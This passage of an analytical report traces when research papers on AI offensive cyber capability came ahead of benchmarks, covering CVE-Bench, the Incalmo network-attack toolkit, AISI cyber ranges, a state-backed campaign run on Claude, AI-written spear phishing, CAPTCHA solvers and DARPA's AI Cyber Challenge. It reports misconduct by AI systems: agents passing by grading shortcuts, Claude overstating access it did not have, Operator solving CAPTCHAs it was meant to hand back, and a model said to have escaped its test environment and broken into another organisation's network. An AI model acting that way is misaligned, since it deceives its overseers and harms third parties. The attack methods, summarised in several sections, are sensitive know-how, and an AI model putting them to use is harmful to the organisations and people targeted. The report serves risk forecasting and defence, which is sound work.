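The agents tested included the group's team system, now with sqlmap added. Database theft made up 68 percent of its successes when it had no description of the flaw, which Zhu and colleagues attribute to sqlmap, a conventional tool of the kind Rohlf had mentioned. AutoGPT, a general-purpose agent framework with no security specialists, had the highest success rate over five attempts. It sometimes succeeded by exploiting an easier flaw than the intended one. Cybench's own agent, designed for puzzles, had a success rate of 2.5 percent even with descriptions.

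Scores then rose quickly. According to *CyberEvolver*, OpenAI reported in February 2026 that GPT-5.3-Codex scored 90 percent on a 34-task subset of the original 40-task benchmark. *CVE-Bench v2.0* describes how Zhu, Kellermann and Kang later tightened the grading so that agents could not pass by taking shortcuts. Some of the 90 percent may therefore not have been genuine exploits.

### How far ahead the papers were

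The website paper was not clearly ahead of benchmarks. Yang and colleagues had published InterCode-CTF scores for GPT-4 working alone four months before it, although Kang said that the group had been the first to show what language-model agents could do in cybersecurity, as Adams (2024) reports in *How CS professor and team discovered that LLM agents can hack websites*. In April, Fang and colleagues described their February targets as resembling capture-the-flag exercises, but the paper did add longer attacks.

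The one-day paper is stronger evidence that papers can show capabilities before benchmarks do. The puzzle benchmarks of 2024 could not have shown an agent exploiting a published flaw in real software. Google DeepMind's tests of March 2024 had also produced weaker results, which Fang and colleagues attributed mostly to differences in the prompt. Outsiders could not easily check that explanation without the prompt. If the capability is exploiting at least some real flaws from a description, the April preprint showed it 11 months before CVE-Bench.

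If the benchmark must match the papers' success rates, their apparent lead is longer but less reliable. CVE-Bench scores were well below 87 percent in March 2025 and reached 90 percent by February 2026, which gives the April preprint a lead of 11 to 22 months and the June preprint a lead of 9 to 20 months. Both ranges are probably too long, because the 2024 targets were easier and made the papers too optimistic about how often agents would succeed. The team system scored no more than 13 percent on CVE-Bench without descriptions, so its 42 percent success rate did not hold on a broader set of flaws.

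CVE-Bench is also not an independent check, because the same researchers wrote the attack papers. They built the benchmark partly because they had seen the limits of their own test sets. In this case, the attack papers came before the benchmark and helped produce it.

The team paper appeared in proceedings in March 2026, about 21 months after its preprint and a month after the 90 percent score. Those proceedings were from EACL, the European conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics, so anyone following only security proceedings would have missed the paper. CVE-Bench had appeared at ICML, a machine-learning conference, and the group's 2026 paper still cites the website and one-day papers as preprints.

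## Incalmo: attacks across a whole network

PentestGPT mostly attacked practice machines one at a time, and the Illinois agents attacked single websites and programs. Organisations often keep valuable data on machines that nobody can reach directly from the internet. In late January 2025, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University and the AI company Anthropic posted *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025), a preprint on attacks that spread through networks of dozens of machines. It found that language models nearly always failed at these attacks when they issued their own commands, but usually succeeded when conventional software carried out their plans.

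### Why a network is harder than a machine

The team modelled one of its test networks on the 2017 breach of Equifax, an American credit bureau. The real attackers got in through a web software flaw that had been public for months. The simulation has two web servers, one of which is a dead end. An attacker has to break into the other, find login details stored on it, use them to reach 48 databases on an internal network, and bring the data back out through the same server.

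An attacker has far more to keep track of in such a network than on a single machine. A password found on one machine may become useful only many steps later, on another. The results of a scan depend on where in the network the attacker runs it. An early failure also keeps the attacker from discovering machines deeper in the network, so an agent that can't get into the web server never learns that the databases exist.

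Errors also accumulate. If each step worked 95 percent of the time and the agent had one try at each, a chain of 5 steps would succeed 77 percent of the time and a chain of 30 steps only 21 percent. Real agents can retry, so their success rate falls more slowly, but attacks on the team's networks took between 5 and 104 tasks.

Earlier systems rarely got far. PentestGPT stopped after at most six commands, and it often tried to hide traces of its activity on the attacker's own computer. In the best of the earlier systems, ExpertPromptShell, the model writes shell commands itself. In the runs the team analysed, 47 to 90 percent of its commands were irrelevant to the attack, and it got 6 to 41 percent of the relevant tasks wrong.

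### The model plans and other software attacks

Incalmo gives the model five high-level tasks to choose from: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher privileges, searching a machine for information, and stealing data. The model combines these tasks in short Python functions. Conventional programs then carry them out and return the results or errors, which the model uses to select its next step. To move to another machine, for example, a program checks which known flaws that machine has, picks a matching exploit from a library and runs it.

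Incalmo also stores most of what it learns outside the model's conversation. One service records every machine, program and password found so far, and another works out which routes through the network are open. The model queries these services when it needs to, which avoids PentestGPT's problem of losing context.

The model therefore never has to write an exploit. To see how much this mattered, the team replaced the five high-level tasks with 19 low-level ones, such as reading a file. None of ten models then succeeded on any of ten networks. When the team instead removed the model's access to the two information services, the model succeeded on one to five fewer networks. In a third experiment, the team replaced all the conventional programs with instances of Claude Sonnet 3.5, and the system failed on all three networks tested.

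The toolkit mattered more than the model. Claude Haiku 3.5, a small model, stole every database in the Equifax network with Incalmo, while the larger and newer Sonnet 4 stole a single file with ExpertPromptShell. The experiments showed that models of the time could plan a long intrusion if something else handled the technical work. "We were surprised by how well it worked," Brian Singer, who led the project, said in Security Boulevard's *And Now, LLMs Don’t Need Human Intervention* (2025).

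### From 5 of 10 networks to 37 of 40

For the first version, the team tested six models on ten networks of 25 to 50 machines. With Incalmo, the models fully compromised five networks and partly compromised four, according to a summary by Anthropic. Without Incalmo, no model completed an attack, and only Sonnet 3.5 stole any data, a single file. The prompts introduced only the toolkit, the scenario and the goal. However, the researchers had built some of the tools with these scenarios in mind, and an attacker would need to add more tools to threaten real networks.

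A later version expanded the test set, now called MHBench, to 40 networks of 22 to 50 machines each. Using Sonnet 4, Incalmo succeeded on 37 networks and ExpertPromptShell succeeded on 3.

The improvement from 5 of 10 to 37 of 40 comes mostly from a looser definition of success. In the later version, a system succeeds if it captures at least one important machine or set of data in at least one of five attempts. By a similar standard, the first version would have scored 9 out of 10. Incalmo captured everything of value on only 9 of the 40 networks and at least half on 21. That is still far better than ExpertPromptShell, which never captured more than 24 percent. Incalmo succeeded in all five attempts on 28 networks.

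When Incalmo fell short, the cause was often poor planning. The model sometimes stopped after its first success without checking for other routes. On the three networks where it failed, it needed to scan from both outside and inside, but it did not seem to account for the results being different.

Successful attacks took 12 to 54 minutes and cost less than $15 in model fees, according to the paper's abstract, although one chart caption gives times of up to 70 minutes. The longest attack described in detail was the theft of all 48 Equifax databases.

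Nobody defended these networks, so the attacker didn't have to avoid detection, and all the flaws it needed were already known. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues, 2026) later measured the effect of defenders, using AI agents for both sides on two MHBench networks. Without a defender, the attacker captured all 6 targets on a network of 6 machines and 20 of 30 on a network of 30. A single defender guarding one machine made little difference on the larger network. When defenders covered every machine, the attacker captured nothing on either network.

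That defence worked partly by blocking traffic. On the larger network, the defending agents blocked so much that every server became unreachable, which a working company could not tolerate for long. The experiment therefore shows that Incalmo's results cannot be carried over to defended networks, but it does not show that AI defenders could protect a network in use.

It is unclear whether *Incalmo* has passed peer review. An online list of papers on AI penetration testing lists it as a preprint with no conference. The later version has sections on ethics, open science and the use of language models, which security conferences commonly ask for, so the team probably submitted it to one. Without a confirmed publication date, its lead over benchmarks can be measured only from the preprint's date.

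### When a model no longer needed the toolkit

A specialised scaffold can show early what later models will do without one. The elicitation lead measures how early:

*Elicitation lead = date a later model succeeds with ordinary tools − date a model succeeds with a specialised scaffold*

In January 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had completed the Equifax simulation with only a command line and Kali Linux, a version of Linux that comes with common hacking tools. Under the same conditions, Sonnet 3.5 had stopped without scanning the target network. Sonnet 4.5 recognised the vulnerable web software and wrote a working attack on the flaw from memory.

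Anthropic had released Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September 2025, so the elicitation lead was 8 months if measured to the model's release, when anyone with access to it could in principle have carried out such attacks without Incalmo. The lead was 12 months if measured to the report, which made this publicly known.

Both figures depend on what counts as success. Sonnet 4.5 succeeded in two of five trials. In Anthropic's comparison, it took at least two database files, while Sonnet 3.5 with Incalmo took all 48. If one file is enough, Sonnet 4 had already succeeded through ExpertPromptShell, and Anthropic released that model in May 2025, four months after the preprint. If the attacker has to take every file, the lead had not ended by January 2026. It also had not ended on five of the nine networks in Anthropic's test, where Sonnet 4.5 could make no meaningful progress without the toolkit.

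The gap narrowed further in 2026. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.6 with standard tools on eight MHBench networks for an hour each, without defenders. The model captured 67 of 164 targets, including every target on the four small and medium-sized networks. The networks had at most 30 machines, and some were much smaller than those in the Incalmo paper, so the results are not directly comparable with that paper's 37 out of 40.

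### The AI Security Institute's cyber ranges

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, provides a more independent comparison. Its simulated company network, The Last Ones, requires an attacker to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to stealing data from a protected internal database. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), AISI's agent had ordinary hacking tools and some additional security software. None of these tools reduced an intrusion to five commands.

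| Range | Simulated target | First to complete it | Success | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Small, weakly defended company network | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | April 2026 |
| Cooling Tower | Industrial control system | A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 attempts | May 2026 |
| Zero Energy | Hardened company network | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra | All completed runs | 1 December 2026 |

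In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps in The Last Ones, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6, the next best model. The first version of Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, where it got stuck on the ordinary computer network before reaching the industrial equipment. The newer version completed Cooling Tower, and it completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10 attempts.

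The Incalmo preprint appeared about 15 months before the first completion of The Last Ones. In both tests, an agent works without human help, crosses several machines and steals data from a network with no active defenders. But The Last Ones is harder, and the model has to do the technical work that Incalmo's programs did for it. Part of the 15 months is therefore the time models took to learn that work, and the lead over a properly matched test would have been shorter. The preprint had no lead over MHBench, the Incalmo team's own benchmark.

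Readers of the institute's partial scores could also have seen models improving before any of them finished. With the same limit on computation, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6 in February 2026. A test that recorded only complete successes would not have shown this gradual rise.

Zero Energy is a much harder test. The institute spent five months building it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. The test represents a company doing sensitive research, with separate corporate, management and research networks and automated protection on its machines. The builders did not plant a route for an attacker to find. The models started with a connection to the network but no login details for its Windows systems, and had to gain administrative control of the research network.

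Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The institute's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

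The set-up gave the models some help. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that a misconfigured router let them reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines. The institute had also turned off some Windows protections for technical reasons, and neither people nor AI responded to the intrusions. The developers' cyber safeguards were off too, so the results describe capabilities that members of the public may not be able to use.

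Even so, Zero Energy showed a capability that Incalmo had not. Incalmo chose from a library of known exploits on networks that its builders had made vulnerable. On Zero Energy, the models ran experiments, built and repaired their own tools, and found routes that AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes as unintended. PentestGPT and the Illinois papers had shown nothing comparable on a hardened network either, so the cyber range showed this capability before any of the three.

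### The espionage campaign of 2025

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected attackers using Claude to break into real organisations. They targeted about 30, including large technology companies and government agencies. Anthropic called the group GTG-1002, judged it to be sponsored by the Chinese state, and published its findings that November. Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, calls this the first publicly documented campaign in which a state-backed group used a leading model as a main operator, in its analysis *From AI-assisted to AI-orchestrated*.

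The Incalmo preprint gave at most about 8 months of warning before the campaign was detected. Other defenders learned of the campaign only when Anthropic published its report, about 10 months after the preprint.

Like the Carnegie Mellon researchers, the attackers in this campaign got a general-purpose model to run long intrusions by building the right software around it. They connected Claude Code to familiar open-source security tools and put most of their effort into the software that joined them. People set the objectives, while the system explored networks, exploited weaknesses, moved between machines and collected data. There is no sign that the attackers copied Incalmo, and the idea was obvious by then.

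The real campaign only partly matches the paper, differing mainly in autonomy and reliability. Claude often exaggerated its results in the campaign, claiming access it did not have or presenting public information as a discovery. People had to check its findings, which slowed the work. Incalmo's software did not need a human checker because it recorded directly which machines it controlled. The campaign's targets were also working organisations with whatever defences they had.

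A stricter match would require an intrusion carried out without human control. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) describes one that had occurred by July 2026, in which an AI model escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network on its own. The warning time from the preprint to July is about 18 months. But that model discovered new flaws in the process, which goes well beyond what Incalmo could do.

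Under either reading, the paper was available as a warning before the first campaign, and the matching benchmark results came too late. When Anthropic detected GTG-1002, it had not yet released Sonnet 4.5, and the first completion of The Last Ones came seven months later. The attackers needed a model that could do most of the work with good software and some supervision, not one that could finish such a range with ordinary tools. The January preprint had already made this kind of assisted attack look feasible.

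### What a laboratory learns from its own paper

Anthropic helped carry out the Incalmo research, so it did not need a conference or even a preprint to learn the result. Other developers had little need of one either, because the team notified model providers in advance so they could add safeguards. The case is therefore no evidence that following security conferences would have helped the companies that decide how to protect these models.

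Outsiders, such as forecasters, government testers and companies defending their own networks, could learn of the result only from what the researchers published. The preprint was available from January 2025, but Security Boulevard's article appeared only that August, a month before Anthropic detected the campaign. Incalmo therefore counts as a case of an attack paper preceding independent benchmarks, though the early notice came from the preprint.

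The close connection also benefited Anthropic, which went on to test its own models on the Equifax simulation and other networks, much as the Illinois group used its experience with attack papers to build CVE-Bench. But knowing about the capability did not enable Anthropic to prevent attackers from using it, and GTG-1002 ran its campaign on Claude.

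## Agents that browse: personal data, phishing and CAPTCHAs

The attacks described so far exploited flaws in software. Criminals also collect personal data, impersonate people and write deceptive emails, and for these tasks an agent needs a web browser more than hacking tools. Two papers at the USENIX Security Symposium in August 2025 tested browsing agents. In one, a team at the South Korean university KAIST had agents research people and write deceptive messages. The other introduced Halligan, an agent that solves CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out automated programs.

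### Researching and deceiving people

In *When LLMs Go Online*, Kim, Song and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash as they stood in July 2024. Each model worked from memory alone, with a search engine, or with a search engine and tools to open pages and follow links.

The simplest task was to start from the names of ten leading universities, list their computer science professors and find the professors' contact details. With all the tools, GPT-4o identified 570 professors and found email addresses for 95.9 percent of them, offices for 91.2 percent and phone numbers for 71.4 percent. Claude identified 612. From memory alone, Claude listed 1,384 names, but only 795 were correct. Only agents that could open pages were any good at listing the professors' students. Gemini refused the task.

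The paper's abstract gives the agents' "precision" as 95.9 percent, but the team asked for each detail five times and counted a success if any answer was right. An attacker would not know which of the five answers was right. The information was already public, and criminals have long collected such data by writing a program for each website, a step the agents made unnecessary.

For the second task, agents wrote social media posts in the names of 50 professors. Three language models then voted on whether the professor was likely to have written each post. When the post recommended research on AI, GPT-4o's version passed the vote 93.9 percent of the time with full web access and 75.5 percent without it. When the post made the more doubtful claim that language models are highly secure against misuse, the rates were 73.5 and 40.8 percent. Human reviewers agreed with the models on more than 90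 percent of a sample. The team had no genuine posts for comparison, so it is unclear how many of those would have passed.

The third task was spear phishing, which means sending a deceptive email tailored to its recipient. Agents received only an email address, searched for its owner and wrote a message containing a link. Kim and colleagues showed each of 60 volunteers seven emails written for them and asked what they would do. Among general-purpose emails, those from Claude with web search did best, and 26.67 percent of volunteers said they would click the link. Web search doubled GPT-4o's rate but raised Claude's by less, and it made no difference to Claude's rate among volunteers who worked outside universities.

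The highest click rate for any of the seven emails was 46.67 percent, or 28 of the 60 volunteers. The abstract wrongly presents this figure as an increase, saying that agents "boosted" the click rate by that amount. The rate is also based on survey answers, which may differ from what people would do with a full inbox.

The main finding has nevertheless held up. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (USENIX Security 2026) also used a system that searched for each recipient and wrote the email automatically. Personalised emails had almost three times the click rate of generic ones and cost about 3 cents each. Kim and colleagues had estimated 2.7 cents with GPT-4o and 3.9 cents with Claude. Their other two tasks cost no more than 3 cents per target, and none of the three took longer than 23 seconds on average. Kim and colleagues also found that models with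 web access refused harmful requests less often.

### A new use of an old ability

Benchmarks had been measuring web browsing for more than a year when Kim and colleagues posted their preprint in October 2024. *WebArena* (2023) has 812 tasks on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and a software development platform. GPT-4 completed 14.41 percent of them in July 2023, compared with 78.24 percent for humans. *OSWorld* (2024), which tests the use of a whole computer, reported success rates between 0.99 and 12.24 percent that April. Scaffolds made a large difference here too. *WebOperator* (2025) compares systems that all use GPT-4o and lists scores from 19.2 to 53.0 percent on WebArena.

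Finding a professor's phone number is easier than most WebArena tasks, so a reader of the benchmark could have guessed that agents would manage it. Kim and colleagues showed that fraudsters could use the same ability, and how little it would cost them. WebArena and OSWorld could not have shown this however well agents performed, because they do not score agents on deceiving people. The paper was ahead of the benchmarks because of this gap in testing, so its lead does not suggest that researchers noticed a jump in ability early.

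OpenAI released Operator, a commercial agent with its own browser, on 23 January 2025, three months after the preprint and almost seven months before the conference. According to OpenAI's *Computer-Using Agent* (2025), the underlying model scored 58.1 percent on WebArena, barely above the previous best of 57.1, and 38.1 percent on OSWorld, where the previous best was 22.0. OpenAI had trained it to refuse many harmful tasks and to ask the user before sending an email. A developer that waited for the proceedings would have read about these risks half a year after releasing its product.

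The warning time for the three attacks is unknown because, as Guo and colleagues noted, incident reports seldom reveal what the AI contributed.

### CAPTCHAs as a test of seeing and acting

A CAPTCHA (Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart) is a puzzle that a website sets to check that a visitor is human. In early versions, people typed out distorted letters, which programs could read with more than 99 percent accuracy by 2014. In later ones, visitors pick out photographs of buses, slide a piece into a jigsaw or turn a picture of an animal to face a given direction. More than a quarter of the million most popular websites use CAPTCHAs, and 94 percent of those use visual ones, according to *Robot Visions* (2026).

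These CAPTCHAs are useful for testing agents because they combine abilities that other tests often separate. The agent has to read an instruction, interpret a picture, click or drag in exactly the right place and notice how the page has changed. The website scores the answer automatically.

Programs designed for one type of puzzle had been beating CAPTCHAs for years. *CAPTCHAs in the Agentic Era* (Salman and Bicakci, 2026) cites a system that used image-labelling services to solve 70.78 percent of the image puzzles in reCAPTCHA v2, Google's widely used service. In September 2024, a team at ETH Zurich reported solving all of them (Campus Technology, *New Research Confirms AI Can Exploit Image-Based CAPTCHAs, Alternatives Needed*, 2024). Websites could defeat such a program by switching to a different kind of puzzle, until somebody retrained it.

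A general solver would remove that defence. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues presented Halligan as the first such solver. It uses GPT-4o and treats every puzzle as a search for the arrangement that best fits the instructions, without training on particular types. It solved 1,577 of 2,600 test puzzles across 26 types, or 60.7 percent. The project website describes this as "on par with baselines", so Halligan's advantage over earlier solvers was the variety of puzzles it could solve. On reCAPTCHA v2 alone, it solved 68.0 percent, well below the ETH Zurich result.

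Misreading the task caused fewer than 4 percent of Halligan's 1,023 failures. Teoh and colleagues attribute 47.7 percent to errors in comparing possible answers and 27.4 percent to nearly correct answers, such as a slider a few pixels off. PaperTrace's *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, a third-party summary of their paper, gives success rates of 65 percent on puzzles that involve clicking or swapping and 29 percent on those that involve dragging or sliding.

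The team also tested Halligan on live puzzles for 30 days by having it work for a commercial service that pays people to solve CAPTCHAs. It solved 70.6 percent, and 17 of the 26 puzzle types were missing from the test set. The rate was higher than on the test set probably because the mix of puzzles was different, not because Halligan was better at unfamiliar ones. By PaperTrace's figures, three providers absent from the test set supplied 1,873 of the 3,000 live puzzles, and Halligan solved 84 percent of those. It solved only 25 and 33 percent of the puzzles from the two hardest providers. The live trial is still strong evidence that Halligan generalizes, because the team could not have tuned it to puzzles they had not seen.

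### The benchmark that came out first

Builders of web benchmarks had mostly avoided CAPTCHAs. Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Open CaptchaWorld* that AgentBench and VisualWebArena, a version of WebArena with images, excluded pages that contained them. A high score on these benchmarks therefore did not show whether an agent could get past the CAPTCHAs on many real sites. In 2026, Wu, Hu and colleagues wrote in *MirrorCAPTCHA* that existing agent benchmarks still "largely ignore" the problem.

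The benchmark Open CaptchaWorld came out on 30 May 2025 with 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best agent, which used OpenAI's o3, solved 40 percent, and humans solved 93.3 percent. Halligan's paper came out in August, about two and a half months later. It seems to have no preprint, but the second version of its code archive, *Halligan* (2025), came out on 21 June.

| Made public | Work | Puzzles | Best result |
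|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | *Oedipus* | 4 types that require reasoning | 63.5%, with GPT-4 or Gemini |
| September 2024 | ETH Zurich solver | reCAPTCHA v2 only | 100%, with a specialised image model |
| 30 May 2025 | Luo and colleagues | 20 types | 40%, with o3 |
| August 2025 | Teoh and colleagues | 26 types | 60.7%, with GPT-4o |

If Open CaptchaWorld's 40 percent and Halligan's 60.7 percent count as roughly the same success rate, the benchmark result came first. The two scores are hard to tell apart statistically because each agent on Open CaptchaWorld attempted each puzzle type only once. The 40 percent probably represents 8 puzzles out of 20, which is compatible with a true rate from about 19 to 64 percent. If the two rates count as different, the matching benchmark result came in June 2026, when *HLL* (2026) reported high overall performance for Claude Opus 4.6 on ten families of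 interactive puzzles, although the model still made errors in selecting icons in order and rearranging boards. Halligan would then have led outside benchmarks by about 10 months, though it had no lead over its own test set.

GPT-4o scored 5.7 percent on Open CaptchaWorld with a general browsing scaffold, compared with 60.7 percent inside Halligan on the other test set. Some of the difference comes from the puzzles, because Luo and colleagues left distorted text and simple image selection out of Open CaptchaWorld as too easy. But a gap this wide suggests that the benchmark score also understated what GPT-4o could do with a better scaffold.

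An earlier preprint, *Oedipus* (Deng, Ou and colleagues, 2024), has a stronger claim to have come first. It had language models break reasoning CAPTCHAs into simpler steps. In May 2024 the team, which included PentestGPT's lead author, reported success rates of 63.5 percent on four commercial types and 44.1 percent on two newer types that it had not used in designing the system. The second figure is close to o3's 40 percent a year later. Two types are weak evidence that the method works generally, but the preprint had already shown that a language model could solve kinds of CAPTCHA that no published program had solved. Halligan extended this from a handful of types to dozens.

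Halligan came out after Open CaptchaWorld because of publication delay. USENIX's last deadline for an August meeting is in January, so the team must have had its main results months before the benchmark came out. If the team had posted a preprint when it submitted the paper, the preprint would have preceded the benchmark by at least four months.

General-purpose agents then caught up quickly on the most common puzzles. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 60 percent of reCAPTCHA v2 challenges, Gemini 2.5 Pro 56 percent and GPT-5 28 percent. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 less than two months after Halligan's publication, so if 60 percent counts as matching Halligan's 68, the elicitation lead on this type of puzzle was short. In December 2025, *COGNITION* tested seven models on 18 CAPTCHA types and found that they recognised objects easily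 but still struggled to count and to point to a precise location.

### CAPTCHAs in real use

Ordinary users saw browsing agents pass CAPTCHAs at about the time the research appeared. OpenAI designed Operator to hand CAPTCHAs to its user, but in a session described in BGR's *Watch ChatGPT's Operator AI Agent Solve A CAPTCHA Like A Human*, the user refused and the agent solved them all. The article is undated, but OpenAI merged Operator into ChatGPT agent on 17 July 2025, so the session was probably before Halligan's publication. Later in July, ChatGPT agent clicked through an "I am not a robot" check, which is much easier than solving Halligan's puzzles. OECD's *ChatGPT Agent's Ability to Bypass CAPTCHA Raises Security Concerns* (2025) classed this as a hazard, since no harm had resulted.

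Criminals could already get past CAPTCHAs without either the paper or the product. Castle's *How we detected a CAPTCHA solver in the wild* describes an attack on a gaming platform in which bots used a commercial solving service. Such services charged between $0.80 and $2.80 per 1,000 puzzles. Halligan's model fees were $2.40 per 100, or $24 per 1,000, roughly 9 to 30 times as much. A general agent was therefore an expensive way to open accounts in bulk. Its advantage would be in solving unfamiliar puzzles, which it might meet during a longer task.

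## The DARPA AI Cyber Challenge and CyberGym: finding new flaws

In the earlier cases, agents mostly attacked flaws that somebody had already documented or planted. Finding an unknown flaw is harder, and it matters more to defenders because no patch exists yet. Most of the early public evidence that AI systems could do this came from a government competition, a company blog and a benchmark.

### The competition

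DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, ran the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025 with its health counterpart, ARPA-H. Teams competed for $29.5 million in prizes by building automated systems that found and patched flaws in large open-source programs. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organisers, reports that 42 teams entered. Seven advanced from the semifinal in August 2024 to the final. The scored round began in late June 2025, and DARPA announced the winners on 8 August.

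The organisers planted flaws in copies of real programs, such as the file-transfer tool curl and the network analyser Wireshark. They modelled most of the flaws on old ones but wrote them by hand, so that language models could not simply remember the answers. Systems had 12 hours for tasks where the flaw could be anywhere in the program, and six hours for tasks where it lay in a recent change to the code.

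A system earned up to two points for proving that a flaw existed, by producing an input that made the program crash or misbehave, and up to six for a correct patch. Late submissions earned less, and inaccurate ones reduced a team's score. The final ranking is therefore a poor guide to which system was best at finding flaws. The team 42-b3yond-6ug had the second-highest score for finding them but came sixth overall, partly because it lost most of its patch points to a software bug.

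Each finalist could spend $85,000 on cloud computing and $50,000 on language models over about 143 hours. The rules prohibited human interaction, according to the runner-up, Trail of Bits (2025). The systems could use approved commercial models but had no general internet access.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found by at least one team | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
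| Patched by at least one team | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Unplanned real flaws found | 1 | 18 at the announcement, 25 in a later count |

The final's figures come from DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), which first gave the number of planted flaws as 70 and later corrected it to 63. It describes the 68 percent patched as a share of the flaws the teams found, but the 43 patched flaws are 68 percent of all 63 planted and 80 percent of the 54 found. The later count of 25 real flaws is from Zhang and colleagues, who report that every finalist found at least one and that the teams patched 12.

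The rise from 37 to 86 percent does not measure how much AI improved in a year, because the tasks and budgets changed too. Breakdowns also affected scores in the final. Trail of Bits stopped making progress after the third of seven phases, probably because one program needed about a terabyte of disk space. Zhang and colleagues conclude that reliability explained most of the score gap between teams.

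### What a flaw cost

DARPA put the average cost at $152 per task and contrasted it with bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws and which range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. The comparison is misleading because the $152 in DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* is the cost of one success of any kind, which could be a proven flaw, a patch, a judgement on somebody else's bug report or a bundle of these.

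The seven teams spent $359,000 in the final, including $82,000 on language models. At DARPA's figure of $152 per success, that would pay for about 2,360 successes. But the submissions Zhang and colleagues list total only 590, excluding duplicates, and some of those were wrong. DARPA's figure therefore probably includes repeats. The last-placed system alone submitted more than 1,200 inputs that triggered the same flaw.

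The winner, Team Atlanta, spent $103,300 and found 43 flaws, or about $2,400 per flaw, including patches. That is cheap for a serious flaw, but the figure excludes the cost of two years of development.

### Fuzzing and language models in Atlantis

Team Atlanta's researchers came from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and the South Korean universities KAIST and POSTECH. Its system, Atlantis, combines language models with fuzzing, an established method of feeding a program huge numbers of randomly altered inputs to find ones that crash it. Fuzzers are fast, but a program that checks whether a file is valid before processing it will reject nearly everything a simple fuzzer produces.

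*ATLANTIS* (Kim, Han and colleagues, 2025) describes separate subsystems for C programs, Java programs, both languages together, patching, and reviewing bug reports. The team designed them to work independently and gave them different strategies so that one failure would not stop the whole system. In the C subsystem, several fuzzers run side by side and share useful inputs, while language models write new starting inputs and small programs that generate more inputs.

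The most ambitious component, described in Team Atlanta's *MLLA*, gives most of the search to five language-model agents. One identifies where untrusted data enters the program, and two others map the functions that the data can reach. A fourth judges which suspicious places are likely to contain real flaws. The fifth writes programs that generate inputs to trigger them. The fuzzers then vary those inputs, so one that narrowly fails to trigger a flaw can still lead to a crash.

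These agents helped find at least seven distinct flaws in the final. Their exact contribution is unknown because the team had turned off detailed logging to save money.

Zhang and colleagues provide a better estimate of what language models added across all the teams. They ran ordinary fuzzing on the final's programs under laboratory conditions, for up to six hours at each entry point. It found 34 of the 63 planted flaws (30 of the 40 in C but only 4 of the 23 in Java). The finalists found 22 flaws that this fuzzing missed, and Zhang and colleagues attribute most of that advantage to the models. Three teams had added little except language models to basic fuzzing, and all three found several of these flaws.

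In 15 of the 22 cases, the system was told which code had changed, so the models did best when the search was narrowed. They also handled complicated file formats and encodings well. They failed when triggering a flaw required several cryptographic steps in a row, because small errors accumulated.

It is less clear whether models or fuzzers found the real flaws. Of the 18 that DARPA announced, 12 were in Java programs, where fuzzing had done badly on planted flaws, which suggests that the models found them. But the fuzzers' starting inputs for Java were also poorer, so earlier testing may have left easier flaws behind.

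The systems continued to find flaws after the final. DARPA offered finalists another $1.4 million to use their systems on important software, and the systems had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive. Others had trouble using them because the teams had built them for cloud infrastructure that no longer existed. *OSS-CRS*, a 2026 paper on making the systems portable, reports that an adapted version of Atlantis found ten new bugs in eight projects.

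### Big Sleep

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, and Project Zero, its team of security researchers, jointly developed a flaw-finding agent called Big Sleep outside the competition. The team gave the agent recent changes to SQLite, a widely used database program, and asked it to look for related problems that remained unfixed (Google Project Zero, 2024). The agent, running on Gemini 1.5 Pro, found a memory error that an attacker could probably have exploited. The team reported the error in early October 2024, and SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release.

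The team then tried to find the same flaw by fuzzing and failed after 150 hours of processor time. It still thought a fuzzer built for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep at finding flaws. A success rate also can't be calculated from one success, and people had chosen the program and filtered the changes the agent examined.

According to Google Cloud, the Big Sleep agent and Google's threat analysts later identified a critical SQLite flaw that only attackers knew about and were about to use, and Google reported it in time for a fix.

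### CyberGym

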